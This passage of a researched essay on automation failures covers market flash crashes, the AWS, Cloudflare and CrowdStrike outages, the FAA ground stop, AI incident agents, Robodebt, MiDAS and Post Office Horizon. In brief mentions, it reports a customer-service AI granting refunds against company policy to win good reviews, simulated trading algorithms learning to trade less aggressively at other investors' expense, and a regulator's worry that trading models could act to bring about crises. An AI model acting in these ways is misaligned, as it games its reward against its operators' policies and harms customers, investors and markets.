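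A similar swing hit US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and came back, a big move for a market that investors widely treat as the safest. Five US agencies investigated and jointly reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but they did not explain those twelve minutes. Automated firms were doing more than half of the trading, and dealers of all kinds had reduced the amounts they offered to buy or sell. No program seems to have malfunctioned. Prices recovered without a trading halt, so when a recovery does follow a halt, the halt did not necessarily cause it.

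Much smaller spikes and crashes are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 in American share prices from 2006 to early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each lasted less than a second and a half, and the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in all. Events too short for a person to react to were much more common than slightly longer ones, which the researchers took as a sign that programs were trading only with other programs.

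Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed most of these events to a type of order, allowed under American rules, that sweeps through several exchanges at once. A large one can instantly use up all the offers near the current price. If they are right, many of the spikes came from a single badly executed order rather than from programs reacting to each other. Either way, people had no time to intervene, and they rarely needed to because the price usually recovered right away. The number of spikes is therefore weak evidence of harm, though it is good evidence of how often markets move too fast for people to supervise.

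### What the safeguards did

A trading halt gives people time to think, and exchanges can call one without understanding the problem. American exchanges agreed on market-wide halts after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day.

The five-second trading pause in 2010 was too short for anyone to think, but it gave buyers time to place new orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits its pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in this conclusion, but the 2014 study by Kirilenko and colleagues also recommends more pauses of this kind. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed during the crash, so traders were unknowingly seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started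 immediately afterwards. The pause and the labels came so close together that either might have caused the recovery.

Halts can also shift the problem to other exchanges. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other large companies during the crash, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and the prices kept falling there. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, a 2012 study by Ananth Madhavan, found that the division of trading among many exchanges helped explain the most extreme price movements.

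Regulators responded by banning the absurd placeholder offers and, from 2013, by introducing price bands. If a share stays at the edge of a band around its recent average price, trading in it stops everywhere for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 the bands themselves caused trouble. Shares opened sharply lower after falls in China, and SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and funds. Dealers in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that people trade like a single share, work out a fund's value from the shares inside it. With many of those shares halted or not yet open, dealers could not value the funds and pulled back from trading. Some large funds fell by more than a third, although the shares they held had fallen much less, and the bands then halted the funds as well. Every halt followed its rule, yet the episode fits Perrow's warning that safeguards add new interactions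 better than most of his own examples do.

In March 2020 the halts worked as planned. Trading across the American stock market stopped for 15 minutes on four days that month, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 percent. Share prices kept falling for part of the month because a pause in trading could not remove the threat from the pandemic. Government bonds also became hard to sell, and the Federal Reserve bought about a trillion dollars' worth within weeks. Automation did not cause this crisis, but the crisis showed that halts only give people time to respond, and that the central bank can spend very large sums to rescue markets.

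Trading halts apply to a whole market or a single share. To stop one firm's program, the SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have automatic limits that block mistaken or excessive orders. It was in force when Knight failed, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case brought under it.

Knight had reviewed its own compliance with the rule. The reviewers listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. Like the AI developers whom Kroll and colleagues criticise, they checked individual parts but not the system as a whole. Eight senior employees then signed statements, and the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, all of them believed the firm was complying.

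After Knight, exchanges began to offer kill switches that cut off a firm's orders, and since 2018 European rules have required firms with trading algorithms to have one. In May 2022, Citigroup's controls only partly stopped a mistaken order. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Hard limits in Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a selling program. The trader had been able to dismiss a list of warnings without reading them all, so the warnings, like Knight's 97 emails, did not prevent the error. The trader limited the damage by cancelling the order while the program was still working through it, but by then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares and European share prices had briefly dropped.

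### AI in trading

None of the programs in these cases was AI in the current sense, but regulators expect that to change. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once. Suppose twenty firms each have a 5 percent chance of selling heavily in a given hour. The chance that they all do so together is practically zero if they decide independently, but 5 percent if they all follow the same model.

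The committee also suggested that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. This is closer to a capability-centred worry, because such a model would have to work out how to bring about a crisis. But it need not have anything like a plan. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, trading algorithms all learned to trade less aggressively, at other investors' expense, using only a table of past profits.

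The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, is concerned about many firms relying on a few AI suppliers. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed. Nearly half of the firms in a survey of British finance said they only partly understood the AI they used.

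Both bodies were describing what could happen, and neither blamed AI traders for an actual crash. That offers limited reassurance, because regulators might need years to establish that a group of AI models had caused a sudden fall in prices. The American authorities took five years to accuse Sarao, a single trader using fairly simple software, and experts still dispute how much his trading contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

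### Why the losses stayed bounded

Most trading losses are transfers, which limits the overall harm regardless of safeguards. When Knight sold shares too cheaply, the buyers gained. The loss was ruinous for Knight, but most of the money went to others. Prices can also recover completely, as the E-mini's did within about twenty minutes.

Exchanges can cancel trades, but only within limits. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades made more than 60 percent away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at 59 percent below that price got nothing back. They cancelled few of Knight's trades, but the firm's capital protected everyone else. Brokers must keep some of their own money to absorb losses, so Knight's owners bore the loss before its customers did, and the new investors who rescued the firm could see what they were buying.

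Luck may also have limited the harm, since the record covers only a few large events and none of them happened at the worst time. The Flash Crash was largely over by 3:08 p.m., 52 minutes before the market closed. If it had struck at 3:55, the day's official closing prices might have been wrong. Lenders use those prices to decide whether investors must put up more money, so some funds might have been forced to sell the next morning because of the errors.

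Some of these protections would be easy to copy. A company that lets AI agents spend its money can set a hard spending limit, hold back payments for a day and keep enough cash to absorb a mistake. Other industries cannot copy the most important one, because their harms are not transfers. When a wrong dose damages a patient's health, nobody else gains what the patient loses, and the damage cannot be cancelled afterwards like a trade. An aircraft in flight also cannot halt for five minutes, as a market can.

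## Cloud and software outages

Knight Capital could have ended its losses by disconnecting one router. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider cannot end an outage this way, because the failure is at the provider and cuts the company off along with thousands of other customers.

Problems began at the Northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS needed fourteen and a half hours to get most services back to normal. The best source is AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. There is little reason to doubt its outline, because most of it describes the company's own mistakes.

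### How AWS deleted a live address

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use to store their own data. To reach it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to maintain, so AWS automated the job and split it between two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. An Enactor copies the plan into DNS. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations so that losing one does not stop the updates.

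Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied. It checks only once, at the start, and then works through the addresses one at a time. This is safe as long as the work is quick. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow, and events went roughly as follows (the plan numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is the newest, starts applying it, and keeps having to retry.
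2. The Planner goes on writing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100, relying on a check that is now out of date.
4. Enactor B runs its clean-up routine, which deletes any plan much older than the one it has just applied. That includes plan 100.

Plan 100 was now the live plan, so deleting it emptied the record for DynamoDB's main address. Programs that looked up the address got nothing back. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

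Both Enactors and the clean-up routine followed their rules, so this was an interaction failure. AWS's term, "latent defect", is also fair because the rules were bad. Comparing the two plans again at the moment of writing would have blocked the old one. Programmers call this kind of mistake a race condition, and textbooks routinely cover it.

AWS had a way to look for the flaw, though nothing suggests that anyone there knew about it and let it pass. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues described how AWS engineers check their designs with the kind of automated search that Rushby proposed for cockpits. The search had found a fault in DynamoDB itself that took 35 steps to appear, while the race between the Enactors takes about four. AWS's summary does not mention using such a search on the DNS system.

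The programs followed fixed rules, and a much more capable Enactor with the same stale check would have caused the same damage.

### Twelve hours of recovery

Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage, and had restored the records by 2:25. The outage continued for about twelve more hours, lasting fourteen and a half hours in total.

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual computers, which run on physical servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server and maintains it through a check every few minutes that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases slowly ran out, and AWS does not start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to re-establish all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failed attempt added more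 work to the queue.

Suppose, for illustration, that the manager can handle 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 400 in four minutes. With a queue of 5,000, most attempts expire before the manager reaches them, so it works at full capacity on expired requests and makes no progress while new requests join the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and the system does not recover from it on its own.

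AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers cautiously tried several remedies, to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

The recovery then caused another failure, because new virtual computers were starting faster than a second program could set up their network connections. A third program tested them before they were connected, marked them as failed and took them out of service, then put them back when the next test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing program, and the overload triggered an automatic safeguard that took more machines out of service, including healthy ones. At 9:36 engineers solved the problem by turning the safeguard off.

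Two smaller failures that night resembled those in Perrow's book. AWS's support centre moved to another region, as planned. Its designers had allowed for the account system failing to respond, but it returned wrong responses instead, so customers could not open a support case until 2:40 a.m. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because one step in checking their identity went through Northern Virginia.

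### Cloudflare and CrowdStrike

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage four weeks later, on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the company had changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate entries. The query produced a file listing the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell people from bots, and Cloudflare sent a fresh copy to its entire network every few minutes. The file normally had about 60 traits. The software that read it had room for 200, and it crashed when the duplicates pushed the list past that limit.

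An automated test detected the errors within three minutes, but the engineers took about two more hours to become confident of the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. An older version of the software did not crash but silently gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned people away.

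This outage was an interaction failure that also involved some careless work, since nobody had programmed the software to handle a list that was too long. The engineers did not understand what they were seeing, but no one seems to have ignored a warning. The AI model did not cause the outage, and a better model given the same file would have failed in the same way.

CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024 was simpler and did more harm. Its security software runs in the core of Windows, where one bad instruction can crash the computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new detection rule tried to read a 21st item of data when the software supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but all the earlier tests and rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software had never tried to read it. The tool that checked new rules was also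 built for 21 items. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Restoring 99 percent of the machines took about ten days.

The CrowdStrike outage was mostly a component failure, like Knight's, and no part of it required intelligence, but the harm was much wider. Parametrix, an insurer that covers cloud outages, put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The scale in the first section does not count lost business as property damage, so this was a serious harm and not a catastrophic one. It could have been worse in hospitals. In 2025 Jeffrey Tully and colleagues reported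 signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose internet connections they scanned. They did not measure harm to patients, and CrowdStrike rejected their method.

### Releasing changes slowly

Both companies had sent a change to everyone at once, and both adopted staged release. In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything breaks, and then either expands to a larger group or restores the old version. Like a trading halt, this limits the damage even when nobody understands the fault. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million, and it could have withdrawn the rule before anyone knew what was wrong with it.

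On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished its fixes, another instant worldwide change disrupted about 28 percent of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. A server that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one.

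Staged release catches faults that show up soon and on a few machines. It would not have helped AWS, which had released nothing that night. The lease manager's collapse could happen only with a very large number of servers, so a small trial would have missed it. A staged release would also have missed CrowdStrike's underlying mismatch, which caused no failures for five months.

It is also slow, and security companies have reason to hurry. Cloudflare was sending out its bot file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. A company that takes three days to release a security fix leaves most of its machines open to attack in the meantime. By late 2026 this conflict had become much more serious.

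### The ground stop of November 2026

The best documented American outage of November 2026 happened at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radio and radar links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the government stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) gives the FAA's figures. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop. The network was receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment could easily handle that load, but some of the FAA's equipment is very old. The attempts came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and the network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both.

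The explanation has changed several times. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cited sources who said on the first day that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Juniper, which made the routers at the source of the flood, had already said that its device worked "as it was configured by the installer". On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, blamed a "bad installation". *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026) reports his explanation that a fault in the fibre line had kept the new router from configuring itself.

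The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network poorly, and conceded that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including whether the company had misrepresented its testing. L3Harris denies withholding test logs and says it will cooperate.

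The first of the three questions, whether a part failed or the parts combined badly, now has financial consequences. If the routers were incompatible, the failure was an interaction and nobody in particular is to blame, but if the installation was bad, L3Harris is to blame. The case can't be counted as either kind of failure until the inspector general reports.

The second question is also open. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the router was installed despite a problem with the fibre line. If the installers knew about that problem, someone ignored a warning. But Bedford was surprised that one device at a remote site could flood the national network, which suggests that the FAA did not understand its own system. L3Harris had some reason for confidence because, as Funk notes in *FAA leader to face Congress*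 (2026), it had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also had problems, and if they started before 13 November, better monitoring might have provided an early warning.

All the accounts agree on the third question, since none of them involves AI. The ground stop was serious because it disrupted the whole country, but the FAA was able to order it, and aircraft on the ground are safe. A network failure that kept controllers from talking to planes already in the air would be far more dangerous, and the same routers help carry those conversations.

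### Did rushed patches cause the other outages?

Apart from Microsoft, the other organisations have published much less. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) summarises Microsoft's report on the email outage that began on 12 November. A fix from July had left a hidden defect in some servers, traffic surged, and nearly 14 percent of capacity was out of service for other reasons. At its worst, the outage left more than four in five servers unresponsive. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. The outage is almost exactly the kind of accident Perrow describes, and a Microsoft executive said AI tools had not caused it.

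JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug", Apple blamed an internal update, and the National Security Agency (NSA) blamed routine maintenance for taking down its classified network. None of these explanations is enough to answer any of the three questions.

Officials told Congress little more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and said they were not a coordinated attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

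A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that botched security patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Citing three anonymous people, the Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing, and that the patches were for flaws AI models had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this report but describes it as unverified.

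Warner is well placed to know, but his account and the Sun's may not be independent evidence. The Sun quoted a congressional official, so both could come from the same briefings. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rates the Sun's claim misleading because it contradicts public statements by the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. That is right about the FAA but goes too far about JPMorgan and the NSA, because a bad patch is a software bug and installing patches is routine maintenance.

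Either way, banks are under pressure to patch. Stanciuc cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that an Anthropic model exposed. If each fix had one chance in 10,000 of causing an outage at a given bank, 170 fixes in a month would give that bank a 1.7 percent chance of at least one outage, and 1,400 fixes would give it a 13 percent chance. If hurried testing doubled the risk of each fix, the chance with 1,400 fixes would rise to 24 percent. With dozens of large banks facing that risk, a week with several outages would not be surprising.

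That makes the patching story plausible for the banks and the NSA, but does not show that it is true. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". No official body is responsible for providing a full explanation. The board that reviewed major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, and none of its three completed reviews was about an accident. Bills to create a successor will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

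If the story is true, it is hard to classify by the test of capability. The model's capability did contribute, because a weaker model would have found fewer flaws and left the banks time to test each fix. The banks also hurried because they feared attackers with similar models. But the model did its job correctly, and the banks broke their own systems. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the problem was one of comprehension, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches".

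### Can AI agents close the gap?

AI may be able to understand these systems fast enough when people cannot. Boris Tane, an engineer who has built monitoring tools, proposes that AI agents respond to software faults first and call a person only when they get stuck. Amazon's Kiro team, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that an agent reached a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and that 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read information. However, the team is describing its own product, and a company has little reason to publish investigations that went badly.

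Even so, suppose the 14 minutes is typical. How much it would have helped depends on where the time went in each outage.

| Outage | Start to diagnosis | Diagnosis to main repair | Remaining recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | About 12 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 53 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes for diagnosis and withdrawal together | | About 10 days for 99 percent of machines |

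Cloudflare would have saved the most time, nearly two of the three hours before the main repair. CrowdStrike would have gained something, since fewer machines would have downloaded the bad rule, but its customers spent most of their time on repairs by hand. AWS would have saved only 36 minutes directly, but possibly more overall. The leases ran out gradually, so a shorter outage might have kept the queue small enough to clear. The best argument for Tane's proposal is that small early delays in such a system can cause hours of delay later.

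Independent tests of AI diagnosis are less encouraging, but they are old. Junjielong Xu and colleagues built OpenRCA, a test based on 335 failures in three business software systems, and the best model they reported on, Claude 3.5, found the cause in 11 percent of them. In ITBench, another test from 2025, Saurabh Jha and colleagues reported that agents resolved 13.8 percent of the reliability problems. Current models are much stronger, so these scores don't show what an agent can do now. Repeating the tests with newer models still wouldn't show how an agent behaves in a situation like the one AWS faced at 2:25 a.m., when there was no procedure to follow, because the people who build a test need to know the right answer.

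Hochstein fears that a stuck agent would make matters worse in those situations. That has not happened in any of these outages, but people and simpler programs have done similar things. Knight's engineers spread the fault to seven more servers by removing the working code, and AWS's safeguard withdrew healthy machines. The Kiro figures neither confirm the fear nor rule it out, because if 96.9 percent of calls only read information, about one in 32 does something else, and one wrong change can be enough to make an outage worse.

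One compromise is to give agents read-only access to everything and have a person decide what to do. This keeps most of the speed, since diagnosis is where people are slow, but it does not protect against a confident wrong diagnosis. The signs that pointed to an attack on Cloudflare were real, and an agent looking at the same error counts and unavailable status page might have reached the same wrong conclusion faster.

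An outage could also disable the agent meant to repair it, if the agent runs on the same cloud. During its outage, AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could proceed with the recovery. Cloudflare protects its engineers' tools with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock the engineers out. After the 2025 outages, it built backup access to 18 important services.

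AI may be more useful before an outage than during one. Cloudflare now uses AI models to check every code change against rules that its engineers wrote, many of them after failures. The company says these rules would have blocked the mistakes behind both of its 2025 outages, though this is weak evidence of their value because they were written afterwards. Automated review is still useful because it can check for known mistakes without fatigue. If it misses something, the company is no worse off than before, as long as people keep reviewing the code too.

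Engineers also get less practice when agents handle incidents. The experiments on pilots and doctors suggest that people who rely on automation get worse at working without it, and the same is probably true of engineers. Suppose a team of ten handles 100 incidents a year, so that each engineer leads ten. If agents take over 95 of them, each engineer leads one every two years, and it will be one that the agents could not solve. On 7 April 2026, Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 staff practised using their emergency access. A company that hands its routine incidents to agents would need drills like that much more often, and they would take up some of the time the agents save.

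## Automation in companies and public agencies

Outages are hard to miss, because screens go blank and customers complain within minutes. But a program that sends the wrong bill to one household in fifty can run unnoticed for years, because each affected household may assume that the mistake was its own.

In March 2026 the business channel CNBC popularised the term "silent failure at scale" for this. It comes from Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft. Market Realist's *Expert warns AI’s biggest issue isn’t the mass layoffs* (2026) quotes Ramos as saying that minor errors can compound for weeks or months before anyone notices, "because nothing crashes".

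CNBC reported that an AI system at a drinks manufacturer did not recognise cans with new holiday labels, treated them as a sign of an error, and kept triggering production until the company had several hundred thousand excess cans. It also reported that an AI customer-service agent at another company granted a refund that broke company policy, and the customer left a good review. The agent then began granting refunds freely to earn more good reviews.

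Neither story is well supported. CNBC did not name the companies and relied on security executives at other firms. Retellings disagree on the details. Appalach-AI's blog post *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* says the system classed the cans as defective. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* credits the phrase to IBM and says the refunds went on for weeks.

The story about the cans is plausible. If a production line runs until a camera has accepted *N* cans, and the camera wrongly rejects a share *r* of all the cans it checks, the plant makes *N* ÷ (1 − *r*) cans. With an order for 100,000 and a camera that rejects 80 percent, it makes 500,000. The refund story is harder to believe as told. One review does not change a language model's behaviour unless somebody has set up a way to feed reviews back to the model, for example through a stored memory or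 further training, and CNBC did not describe any such setup.

Starbucks provides a better-documented case. In September 2025 it announced an app from NomadGo that counted milk, syrups and other supplies. Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks dropped the app after nine months, following complaints that it was inaccurate. According to The Next Web, Reuters had reported miscounts in February, and Starbucks responded that the app had improved product availability. About eight weeks later it told NomadGo to stop. NomadGo's chief executive instead blamed a change of leadership and strategy at Starbucks. The errors were noticed fairly soon because baristas could compare the app's count with the shelf. Public agencies have made much more harmful errors that were much harder for the people affected to check.

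### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated process, known in Australia as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The method was simple:

1. The welfare agency obtained the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year.
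2. The system spread that income evenly over the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared each fortnight's average with the income the person had declared.
4. If the average implied an overpayment and the person did not show otherwise, the system raised a debt, to which the agency could add a 10 percent penalty.

By law, however, a person's benefit depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight. For example, a person might have no work for 13 fortnights and then earn $2,000 in each of the next 13. Under a simplified benefit rule, payments fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. While out of work, this person is entitled to the full benefit. The system instead averages their income to $1,000 a fortnight across the year and calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the first 13 fortnights. It bills them $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although they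 owe nothing.

These errors do not cancel out across many people. Most people claim benefits when they are earning little, so averaging tends to move income from months when they had work into months when they needed help.

Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers when needed. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people had contacted the agency, so it could have expected that most people would get an averaged debt by default. By late January 2017 it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled others' unpaid debts.

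In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said no new law was necessary. After the public outcry in early 2017, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality and received a misleading explanation. In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court.

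The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, and found too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

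Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that a lack of understanding causes harm. In the timing formula, detection and diagnosis were complete before the first letter went out, but the government then took more than four years to act. The central rule was unlawful but worked exactly as its designers intended, so this was not mainly a component or interaction failure. The system also needed almost no capability, since the core of its method was division.

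Some people involved in Robodebt did not understand the system, though. The early online version sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same job twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. The agency's compliance officers struggled with it, and the debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could check them. That would have helped people challenge their debts. But the scheme ran for nearly three years after welfare groups had worked out the flaw in December 2016, so someone also needed the power to stop it.

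### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. It cost $47 million, and the state described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS looked for mismatches between claims and other records and could issue a finding of fraud by itself. People who later sued the state said the program sent multiple-choice questions to online accounts that many of them no longer checked, then treated a failure to answer as fraud. Michigan's penalty was four times the amount in dispute, so someone with a $2,000 overpayment could owe $10,000, including the repayment.

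The 93 percent error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from a partial review. The state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 automated fraud findings, and 20,965 of those re-examined were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a fuller review, finished in August 2017, that covered cases in which nobody had appealed.

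| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

In total, the state reversed about 44,100 fraud findings, or 70 percent. In most of these cases, MiDAS had correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud, even though the person had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the person had not earned them during the weeks of the claim. Robodebt made a similar error in Australia two years later.

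The investigators' results suggest that adding a human check is not enough. A person was involved in all 22,589 cases, yet nearly half of those findings were overturned on review. These cases may have been more suspicious to begin with than the ones that did not go to an investigator, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

It is less clear what the people in charge knew in Michigan than in the Robodebt case. Government Technology reports that, according to agency records, officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the system decide alone. State officials refused to explain what caused the false accusations or to confirm or deny that the agency had trouble moving data from its 30-year-old mainframe. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports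 that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud claims when lawyers asked. Officials may have responded this way because they did not understand the system or because they feared being sued.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for the fault. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims had grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. Carr reports that people accused of fraud had their wages and tax refunds seized, had their cars repossessed, lost their homes or went bankrupt. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused.

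### Horizon

Subpostmasters are the self-employed people who run most British post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. If Horizon recorded more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions.

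Horizon contained bugs that reported shortfalls when no money was missing. One came to light in 2015, when a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so the subpostmaster kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

A system can be very reliable overall and still produce many injustices this way. In a network of 10,000 branches, a bug with a 1 in 2,000 chance of creating a false shortfall at each branch each month would leave the accounts right 99.95 percent of the time. It would also create an average of five false shortfalls a month, or 1,200 in twenty years. If real theft caused another ten shortfalls a month, a third of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A manager who defended the system by quoting the 99.95 percent figure would be quoting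 it correctly, but it does not measure how many of the suspects are innocent.

Subpostmasters were poorly placed to discover any of this. Each saw only one branch, and many recall Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

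Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he found senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), Williams also found that some senior people had known of the bugs and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A barrister had warned the Post Office as early as 2013 that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told courts about bugs the witness knew of.

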